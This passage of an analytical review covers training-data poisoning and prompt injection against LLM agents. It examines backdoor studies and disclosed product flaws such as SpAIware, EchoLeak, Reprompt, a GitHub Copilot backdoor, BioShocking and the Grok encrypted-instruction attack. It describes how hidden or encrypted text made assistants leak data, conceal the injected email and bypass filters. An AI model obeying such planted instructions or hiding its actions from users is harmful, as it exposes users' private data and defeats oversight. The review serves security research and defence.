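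The WebArena records also had to pass two automated checks. Separate copies of the model Llama 3.1 70B explored websites, inferred what goal each sequence of steps might have served, and scored how well the steps fitted that goal. Only records with high scores entered the training set. The poisoned records probably passed because the checks tested for coherence, and one extra step didn't make the rest incoherent.

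| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training examples | About 4,000 | About 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 0.60% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.77% | 16.27% |

An attack succeeded if the student sent the data to the attacker's address. The student also got much better at its intended task, which would reassure a developer who checked only task success. The poison doesn't explain that improvement, because the same model reached 41.74% in a related τ-Bench experiment after fine-tuning on clean records, about the same as the poisoned student's score.

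### Whether this is more than prompt injection

Boisvert and colleagues use the attack success rates before and after fine-tuning to answer an objection they raise themselves, that an agent that obeys planted text has simply suffered a prompt injection. The student model obeyed the text some of the time before training and nearly always afterward. An ordinary injection affects the session in which a model reads it, whereas this one changed the student itself, so every copy would have the same weakness.

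The experiment is limited as evidence of a backdoor because the trigger was the injected text itself. The definition separates the trigger t from the instruction j, and a well-hidden backdoor depends on that separation, because the trigger alone should make the agent behave as the attacker wants. Here the attacker still had to give the finished student the full instruction, so the test was an ordinary injection with text that the student had learned to obey. The training still helps the attacker by making that injection more reliable. Training a model on known injections tends to protect it against them, and this experiment may show the same process in reverse. The researchers report no test with differently worded injections, so it is unclear whether the student became more obedient in general or only to this text.

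The second is the choice of baseline. The 17% and 41% come from models with no fine-tuning, and Boisvert and colleagues give no attack success rate for a student trained on clean records. Such a student would learn to use tools competently, which might also make it better at carrying out an injected request, or it might learn to stick to its task. Clean training alone seems very unlikely to raise the rate from 17% to 100%, but the poisoned records may not account for the whole increase.

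Another of their experiments provides better evidence of a true backdoor, although it involved no injection. The attacker supplied poisoned records directly, and the trigger was a passage of ordinary-looking text that gave no command. On τ-Bench, the student never leaked anything when trained with 40 poisoned records, but leaked in 97.13% of tasks when trained with 100. Most of the training data was the same clean material in both cases, so the poisoned records must have caused the leaks.

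The backdoor also carried over from shop tasks to airline tasks. After training on shop records at a 5% poisoning rate, the 7-billion-parameter student leaked data in 82.08% of airline tasks, compared with 1.00% for a 3-billion-parameter student.

One experiment shows that an injection can get into a training set and change the student model, and another shows that poisoned records can create a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. No experiment in the study combines the two. A fuller test would include a student trained on clean records from the same teacher and would try the trigger without the instruction.

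### Screening the records

A developer could check the records before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe text, on the data the deceived teacher models produced.

| Guardrail model | WebArena: poisoned records caught | WebArena: clean records flagged | τ-Bench: poisoned records caught | τ-Bench: clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
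| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

If a filter catches a share d of N poisoned records, N × (1 − d) remain. AprielGuard would leave 1,242 × (1 − 0.693), or about 381, in the web data. Boisvert and colleagues give 372, which would correspond to a detection rate of 70.0%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 200 × (1 − 0.208), or about 158, in the shop data. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that both filters would leave enough poisoned records for attacks to work, because 225 records were enough for some attacks to succeed on WebArena and 100 were enough for nearly all to succeed on τ-Bench.

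This is an inference, since they didn't train a student on the filtered data. The thresholds also come from the experiment with directly supplied records and a different trigger. In that experiment, 225 was the smallest number of records that produced any successful attacks, and it took 454 to reach a 99.1% success rate. About 380 records lies between the two, so the attack success rate for the filtered web data could be high or quite low.

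The figure for the shop data probably overstates how many poisoned records would remain. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the credit card numbers and addresses that fill these conversations, but the researchers counted a detection only when it flagged the message containing the injection. A developer who discarded every flagged record would also remove poisoned records in which the filter had flagged a different message. If the filter flagged poisoned records at least as often as clean ones, at most about 99 of the 200 poisoned records would remain. The developer would also lose half of the clean data, which makes this filter a poor choice anyway.

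AprielGuard's result on the web data is more encouraging than the number of poisoned records it missed suggests. It flagged about 860 poisoned records and no clean ones. A developer who opened a few of the flagged records would find the same planted text in each and could then search the rest of the data for it. The calculation covers only filtering out flagged records, not investigating them.

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the records containing the injection because the injected text had jailbroken them too. That could happen, since a screening model reads the attacker's text like any other model. But the evidence is weak, because both also caught less than 1% of the web records poisoned directly, which contained no injected instruction. AprielGuard caught 3.19% of the directly poisoned records and 69.3% of those containing the injection.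 An injection that reads like a command is easier to spot than a trigger that reads like ordinary text.

### Further training

A backdoor might also disappear as the developer continues training the model. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by taking students trained on heavily poisoned data (half of it poisoned on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena) and fine-tuning them on thousands of clean examples. Attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena, where the clean examples came from the same source as the original training data. An outsider could expect to plant far less poison, and the resulting weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

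They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. The starting model had a 5% poisoning rate, and its scores match those of the model poisoned directly. It was trained on 200 shop tasks and rewarded for each one it completed. After three rounds, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

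Boisvert and colleagues point out that rewarding the model for completing the task does not discourage it from leaking data, since it can do both. A simpler reason the leaking persisted is that none of the practice tasks contained the trigger, so the model had no occasion to leak anything. Even with a penalty for leaks, there would have been none to penalize. The experiment shows that ordinary practice does not remove a backdoor, but it did not test what would happen if the trigger appeared during practice.

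*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning examples and relies on the developer's reinforcement learning to strengthen the planted behaviour. This works only if the trigger appears often enough in the practice tasks and the behaviour helps the model earn its reward.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

The sharp jump between 40 and 100 records raises the question of whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. If it depends on their share, large models are safer, because an attacker would have to poison more text as the training set grows.

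Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning in pretraining, the first and largest round of training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

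The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked. Here training-data poisoning leads to a jailbreak, because the attacker can use the trigger later.

Gibberish is easy to teach, however, and the pretrained models had not had the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against taking the result as proof that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

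In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it read a trigger. One trigger was ordinary text of a kind that the victim's own files might contain. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, which the researchers simulated by placing the string in material attached to a harmless task.

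With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in 92.7% of test cases, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With the injected trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. A case counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so a rate of 10.5% could mean that as few as about 0.3% of all attempts worked (10.5% ÷ 32). Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is a fair measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

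Hu and colleagues also measured how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger, which the studies of poisoned skills did not report. The agents never ran the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and ran it in at most 0.06% of samples on the attack tasks with the trigger removed. They also matched unpoisoned models in general ability, so a developer who tested one in the normal way would have had no reason to suspect it.

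The main tests used 100 million tokens of poison (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than Souly and colleagues used. But some attacks on the largest model still worked when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' tests. So a harmful action can survive from a similarly small amount of poison, though these results don't show that it does so reliably.

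Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer everything in German and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included a particular user name, which served as the trigger. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

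Their explanation uses a simple regression model. In a stripped-down form, suppose the strength of the trait is

y = a × task + b × trigger

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned data, both features are always present, so training can learn the sum a + b but not how to divide it. Clarke and colleagues argue that training tends to give the credit to the task, which leaves b small, and the trigger then has little effect in an unrelated conversation. The clean lists have the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push a towards zero. The trigger has to account for the trait, and b grows.

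This complicates the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters. Clarke and colleagues also found that some minimum number is necessary, but above that minimum the clean data strongly affected the result. The two findings may be compatible, because the fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples. Their data therefore always contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger. An agent's training set would usually contain this contrast too, since most records show the same kind of work without the trigger.

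A developer who tests suspicious records by training a model only on them could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless. The same records might do harm once mixed with the rest of the data.

### Votes from ordinary users

Many chatbots ask users to mark an answer as good or bad, and developers use these votes to train later versions (preference training). In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one user could plant a false belief in a model this way. The attacker controls the prompts and the votes but can't write the model's answers. Because the answers vary, the attacker can get the model to state the falsehood some of the time and mark those answers as good.

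This is only loosely direct injection, because the user isn't overriding anyone else's instructions. The harm comes about because the developer treats the vote as an honest opinion. Unlike the person who wrote the supplier's email, this attacker can see each answer and choose which ones to reward.

In the main tests, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 examples built to simulate a user's activity. Of these, 200 came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 65% of the time after the more effective version of the attack. On false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. As in the other studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. A hundred poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%.

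It is much easier to get a model to choose a false answer from two options than to produce it in answer to an open question. When the researchers asked open questions, the model mostly answered from its earlier training, even when up to 40% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. It gave the false answer 16% of the time in a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, but no ordinary user could supply half of a company's feedback.

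Insecure code was the exception. After training with the original 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a security check on website certificates in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Roesner and Kohno's self-improving agents learned to switch off the same check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew both ways of writing the code and only had to change its preference, whereas a belief in the animal had to displace what it knew. If so, votes work fairly well for bringing out unwanted behavior a model has already learned, but poorly for teaching it something new.

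The training method also matters. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single votes. With another common method, which compares pairs of answers, the figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable and conclude that the weakness is general. It did appear under both methods, but the effect was much smaller with paired comparisons.

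To simulate an attacker with direct access to the data, the researchers also wrote poisoned examples themselves, and the model then gave the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Allowing users only to vote on answers, not write them, therefore gives a lot of protection against planted facts, though it doesn't stop the attack on code.

### Poison in synthetic data

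Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that a poisoned model usually doesn't pass the poison to a model trained on its text. They poisoned a model using existing methods, had it answer general questions, and looked for the planted content in its answers. It appeared in less than 0.1% of them, even when attacks on the poisoned model itself often succeeded.

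Few poisoned answers reach the synthetic data because few questions touch the poisoned subject. If a share q of the questions touches that subject and the model gives a poisoned answer to a share r of those, the share of poisoned answers in the synthetic data is about q × r. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions from public training sets, and q never exceeded 0.24% for the subjects they studied. Even if the model gave a poisoned answer to every such question, at most 0.24% of the data would be poisoned. Poisoning the first model more heavily can't raise that limit, because the attacker has no influence over which questions the developer asks.

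A deceived teacher is different because it encounters the attacker's text while working. In WebArena, that text was on the pages the teacher visited, so the attacker influenced what the teacher was responding to. This helps explain how 2.3% of those records were poisoned.

Liang and colleagues describe their result as strong resistance to existing attacks. But a rate below 0.1% doesn't by itself show that a large data set is safe, because the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. In a set of a million synthetic answers, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 poisoned ones, twice the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed. This comparison is loose, because the two teams planted different behaviours at different stages of training, and Liang and colleagues give only an upper limit for most of their attacks.

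The researchers then designed an attack that does spread. It makes the first model produce the planted content in answers to unrelated questions, so the attack no longer depends on anyone asking about the right subject. The second model became about as vulnerable as the first. However, the attack loses some of the secrecy that makes a backdoor useful, because a developer who reads a sample of the synthetic answers now has a reasonable chance of seeing the planted content.

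### Training that makes later injections easier

Poisoned training data can also prepare a model for later injections. In 2023, Jun Yan and colleagues described "virtual prompt injection", in which poisoned fine-tuning makes a model respond to a chosen subject as if its prompt contained an extra instruction. Later researchers poisoned the examples that teach a model to behave well, so that it followed injected instructions more readily. Others planted a trigger that made a model obey any instruction that came with it, despite defences that would normally have stopped the injection.

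In *Malice in Agentland*, an injection poisoned the student's training data, and training on that data raised the success rate of a later injection, which had already worked some of the time before the training.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues with the planted string, the injected text didn't need to contain an instruction because the model had learned in pretraining what to do when it saw the string. A defence that looks for commands in a web page would therefore miss it. Even if the model could tell perfectly who had written each passage, that wouldn't help unless it also stopped reacting to the string. The main reassurance is the attack's low success rate. The ordinary trigger worked far more often and needed no injection, so an attacker who could poison pretraining might not use one.

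### The missing production case

None of these studies reports an injection that reached the training data of a model in commercial use. Boisvert and colleagues followed the whole route from planted text to a changed student model, but they ran both the attack and the training themselves. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the only other direct test among these studies, showed in a simulated pipeline that injected text can corrupt the training data of a safety classifier, which then missed jailbreaks or rejected harmless requests.

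A real attack has four steps: collection, selection, filtering and learning. The experiments measure learning well, at least for small models, and give some evidence about filtering but little about collection or selection. In WebArena, the researchers put the injection on pages that the teacher was visiting. A real attacker would have to guess which pages a company's agents will visit, and would need those agents to follow the injected instructions.

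The most resistant teacher models of late 2026 also follow far fewer planted instructions than Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024. Suppose a web crawl must produce at least 225 poisoned records before any attack works. Even if every poisoned record passed the filters, a teacher that follows half of the injections it processes would have to process 450 of them, and one that follows 0.5% would have to process 45,000. A company's choice of teacher may therefore protect its student models more than any of the four guardrail models did, though a teacher may follow a new kind of injection much more often than it followed those in its tests.

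## Flaws reported in deployed products

Outsiders can't see which examples a company trains its models on, but they can test its products. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish a disclosure report. Many of these flaws also get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of ten.

Most laboratory experiments test a model with a few simulated tools, whereas a disclosure report concerns a finished product with the maker's own filters, permissions and system prompt. Results can differ greatly between the two. Rahman and Kim used planted pages to extract a secret token from GPT-4o in their own set-up, but could not extract it from ChatGPT. A disclosure report shows that an attack was possible but not how often it would succeed, because researchers describe the attempt that worked and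 rarely count the ones that failed. They also tend to run the attack on their own accounts, so a report doesn't show that anyone lost data.

### The review of 36 cases

The review by Brodt and colleagues covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which kill-chain stages each one reached. In the abstract, it reports that at least 21 attacks reached four or more stages, but in the introduction it reports at least 15. Its table lists 22. Fifteen of those date from 2025 or January 2026, which may explain the lower figure.

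| Period | Cases | Reached four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 4.0 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily involved more stages. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three cases are from 2023. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share of attacks reaching that many would have been higher in 2024 than in the later period.

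The way the cases were selected is a bigger problem. Brodt and colleagues call them "prominent" and "popular" but give no criteria for including them. Researchers get attention for new kinds of attack, so a simple three-stage leak that made news in 2023 might have gone unnoticed in 2025. Twelve of the 36 cases are the work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and three of the nine that reached five stages come from studies co-written by Ben Nassi, also an author of the review. A list compiled this way can't establish a trend, even though the attacks are real.

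Products also changed over the period. An attack can persist in an assistant's memory only if the assistant has one, so longer attacks may reflect new product capabilities more than what attackers had learned.

Some of the stage counts are generous. In two of the 22 longer attacks, EchoLeak (described below) and GeminiJack, the "privilege escalation" is only that the product automatically retrieves outside text alongside internal files. GeminiJack is a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that an attacker could exploit by sharing a document. Without that stage, both attacks have three stages, and the number of longer attacks falls to 20. Several other entries, including the Morris II worm, are laboratory studies, not flaws in a particular product.

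Twenty of the 36 cases list data theft as an outcome. Only one, a 2024 study of disguised requests, ends in forbidden content, and none ends in poisoned training data. That is weak evidence that such poisoning doesn't happen, because it would be hard for an outsider to demonstrate. A researcher can show a leak on a personal account in one sitting, but to show poisoning they would have to wait for the company's next model and then prove that the planted text had changed it, without seeing its training data.

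### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory

Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red, describes a flaw he disclosed in ChatGPT's Mac app in September 2024. When a user had ChatGPT read a web page or document containing planted text, the text made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. Every later conversation began with that instruction in the context, which led ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its replies. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and contained what the user and ChatGPT had written, so the app sent the conversation to the attacker when it requested the image.

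The attack required ChatGPT to follow the attacker's instructions twice, once to save the memory and again to act on it. As in Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo experiments, the user supplied the private data later. Rehberger's account gives no sign that the attack had to overcome a refusal, since saving memories and displaying images were ordinary functions. But one version of the planted text stopped working in July 2024, and Rehberger had to find another.

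Rehberger had reported part of the problem, the image route, to OpenAI in April 2023. In December OpenAI added an address check to the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the user's software rather than on OpenAI's servers, so each app needed it separately, and the Mac and Android apps were released without it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could plant memories, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, 17 months after his first report.

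The fix closed only the image route, so a web page could still plant a memory. Embrace The Red advised users to check their stored memories regularly. In October 2024 Rehberger published another attack, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT fetch new commands from a web page the attacker could edit. This attack and Reprompt were the only two of the 36 cases in the review that achieved this kind of remote control through prompts alone.

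### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal data from it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe four steps:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, but it let the message through because the text read like a request to the human recipient.
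2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter meant to remove outside links didn't recognise the format.
4. The employee's app treated the address as an image and requested it automatically. The app could load images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list passed the request on to the attacker's server.

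The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't indicate where the problem came from.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published their accounts on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

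EchoLeak needed all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, but a list of Copilot's tools would have left out one of them, a way to send data out. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but the display of its answer contacted other servers whenever it loaded an image. Even if the rule on approved domains had worked, the attack would still have succeeded against an employee who clicked the link.

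The attack did not have to overcome a refusal by the model, because Copilot is meant to look through an employee's files. Reddy and Gujral say the attack achieved "full privilege escalation", by which they mean that an outsider gained access to internal data. The barriers that failed were the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved domains, all outside the model.

Rehberger demonstrated data theft from Bing Chat in June 2023, and the review by Brodt and colleagues lists other cases from 2024, including one against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak targeted. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. EchoLeak wasn't a breach, since only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

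### Reprompt in Microsoft Copilot

In January 2026 the security company Varonis published *Reprompt*, which describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as if the user had typed it. The injection is direct in that the prompt appears where the user's own text would, but indirect in that someone else wrote it, as with the copied text that Greshake and colleagues describe.

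The prompt asked Copilot to open an address on the attacker's server that included the user's details. The first attempt failed. Copilot usually opened an address only when given a reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. Misleading wording in the prompt supplied a reason, and the protection against leaks applied only to the initial request. After Copilot contacted the server, the server sent back further instructions, each based on the previous answer. The exchange continued even after the user closed the chat. Inspecting the original link revealed how the attack began but not what data it would later take.

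The researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). According to BeyondMachines, the flaw was reported to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026. The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Reprompt comes closer to needing a jailbreak than SpAIware or EchoLeak does, because Copilot did not readily open the address and the attacker had to use persuasive wording to make it do so. Varonis describes this resistance as one of Copilot's safeguards but does not specify whether it came from the model's training or the software around it. The removal of sensitive data was a different kind of barrier, which the attacker bypassed through a gap in its coverage.

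Brodt and colleagues attribute five stages to Reprompt, including persistence. Including persistence is questionable because their definition requires an instruction to survive across sessions, and they record Reprompt's instruction as lasting only for the session.

### A backdoor in software

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. Its Copilot coding agent can write code to address an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Anyone can file an issue on a public project. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published in August 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how an attacker could use one to get a backdoor into the project.

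Trail of Bits built a small web application and filed an issue asking for support for two more languages. The issue also contained text that Copilot could read but a person viewing the page couldn't see. When the project's maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent added the languages and also ran the attacker's script, which replaced one of the application's components with an altered copy. The only trace in the proposed change was an address in a long, automatically generated file that programmers seldom check. After the maintainer accepted the change and ran the new version, the attacker could send commands to the computer running it. Trail of Bits used this to read a system file.

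The attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue, an agent that would obey the hidden text, permission to download and run the script, and a reviewer who missed the altered address. It didn't need access to private data at the time of the injection, so Willison's three conditions don't describe it well, although the finished backdoor could be used to steal data later.

Trail of Bits expected that the agent might refuse a plain request, so it wrote the hidden text to look like an earlier conversation in which the agent had already agreed. Ye and colleagues tested a similar imitation of trusted roles. Trail of Bits doesn't report trying a plain request, so it is unclear whether the disguise was necessary.

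Trail of Bits says only that the backdoor in its demonstration would probably pass human code review. It owned the project and accepted the change itself, so the demonstration doesn't support Brodt and colleagues' statement that the inserted backdoors "pass human code review".

The backdoor in this attack is a component of one application, and Copilot's parameters are unchanged. Training-data poisoning, by contrast, can leave a backdoor in the model itself. Copilot would behave normally on the next project, and the maintainer could remove the backdoor by restoring the original component. If a developer later collected public code for training, the altered application could be included, but a single changed address would probably have very little effect on a model.

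A related flaw, RoguePilot, became public in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers could use instructions hidden in a GitHub issue to take control of the Copilot agent in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment, and through it the whole repository. Copilot processed the issue's text automatically. The security company Orca reported the flaw, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched it.

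### Reports from May to July 2026

Later reports describe the same kinds of attack with new entry points and new ways to extract data. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, discusses an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. Although the user was already entitled to the data, the email could contain images from outside servers, so opening it could leak information to an attacker, including links that let anyone download the user's files. The attack needed an injection, access to the files and a user who opened the email. Because messaging the user is ordinary work for such an agent, the attack had no obvious refusal to overcome.

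In June Varonis described SearchLeak, which affected the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single click could expose emails, security codes and files, according to Varonis's text on the Cloud Security Alliance site. The attack started with a link containing a prompt, as in Reprompt, which Microsoft had patched in the consumer product five months earlier. It needed the model to follow the prompt, but it also relied on two older kinds of web flaw.

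Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but accounts of its severity differ. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called it critical while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, partly because the victim had to click a link. Varonis's text says Microsoft rated it critical. Neither rating measures how likely an employee is to receive such a link.

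Four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July. One attack targeted Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with nine preset tasks, which it starts when the user clicks. The security company Manifold found that another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker chose the task but didn't write any of the text that Claude followed, so this was a failure to check who had clicked, not an injection. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four attacks had the same underlying flaw, but this one fits that description poorly. The other reports included attacks on ChatGPT's connections to outside services and on agents' memories, according to a summary by the security company Adversa AI.

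BioShocking, also made public in July, is a clearer example of an injection followed by a jailbreak and then a disclosure of confidential data. The security company LayerX used a web page to make six AI browsers act as if they were in a game where their usual rules didn't apply. The browsers then copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller makers didn't respond.

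The refusal may have mattered here because the attacker wanted a password, which a browser agent has good reason to protect, unlike the project files in EchoLeak. GPT-4o likewise protected tokens labelled as credentials in Rahman and Kim's experiments. An attacker who wants data that looks secret may therefore need a jailbreak more often than one who wants ordinary documents.

### The August reports on Copilot and Grok

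Varonis published another one-click attack on 18 August 2026. Its own report, *CoSnitch* (2026), names Copilot Personal as the affected product, and the United Nations University states that the attack didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) says that it did, and other news reports repeated this.

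CoSnitch again began with a specially made link. Copilot normally required a click or keystroke before running a prompt from a link. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* reports that the researchers bypassed this control using technical details Copilot had given them. Bypassing it isn't a jailbreak, because the control checks for a person's action regardless of what the request says. Attackers could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory through a web page that the user asked it to summarise. UNU notes that the instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and device changes, and that users had to clear them by hand.

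An attack on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, followed two days later. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page with encrypted instructions that text-scanning filters couldn't read. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code-running tool and followed them. It sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription type and prompts from the conversation, without warning the user or asking for approval. The attack needed only a page that the user asked about, the code tool, the private conversation and the ability to open web addresses. The instructions presented the theft as a technical step, and the report mentions no refusal by Grok.

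The same technique also produced a jailbreak. Adversa AI, acting as the user, gave Google's Gemini encrypted text that imitated Gemini's own reasoning once decrypted. This led Gemini to write material it was trained to refuse. Gemini then encrypted its answer, so a filter checking the output couldn't read that either.

The company's explanation is that a model treats the output of code it has just run as more reliable than a web page. If so, one kind of confusion about sources can lead to either a disclosure or a jailbreak, as Ye and colleagues found in their experiments. But the reported tests can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that encryption hid the text from the filters. Telling the two apart would require giving the models the same text unencrypted with the filters switched off. Adversa AI also gives no success rates, though it says the attack on Gemini worked much less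 often by August than in June.

*Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, labels Grok's use in this case as "directly linked to harm", but the report it summarises describes a demonstration and mentions no victims. Counting such entries as successful crimes would therefore overestimate how often criminals use prompt injection.

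Products also leak data without any injection. In November 2026 the coding agent Grok Build was exposing confidential data. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (2026) blames the agent's default options.

### How makers respond

The table shows how long some of these flaws went unfixed after researchers reported them. For SpAIware, the period starts with the demonstration of the whole attack.

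| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 3 months |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 | At least 77 days |

These five cases don't give a typical repair time, because researchers who wait for a repair before publishing may never publish a flaw that the maker leaves open. Adversa AI published only after xAI had acknowledged its report without offering a date and then failed to answer messages on 4 and 10 August. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok was still leaking data at the time of the news coverage.

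Makers also decide which reports count as security flaws. GitHub says in its bug bounty rules that it already knows about hidden injections in issues, and the rules appear to exclude injection by itself. A report should show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or that a change was merged without the required review. The backdoor demonstrated by Trail of Bits probably wouldn't qualify, because the agent changed only its own project and a person approved the result.

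Such rules may partly explain why most published reports concern data theft and few concern jailbreaks. A leak has an identifiable victim and usually a channel that the maker can close, whereas a jailbreak often has neither. Some companies also have other teams handle jailbreaks. Adversa AI reported its attack on Grok to xAI but didn't report its attack on Gemini to Google, because Google's disclosure programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

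## Attacks observed in use and records of incidents

Evidence of prompt injection outside laboratories and researchers' demonstrations comes from scans of the web, security companies' reports and databases of incidents.

### Injections on the public web

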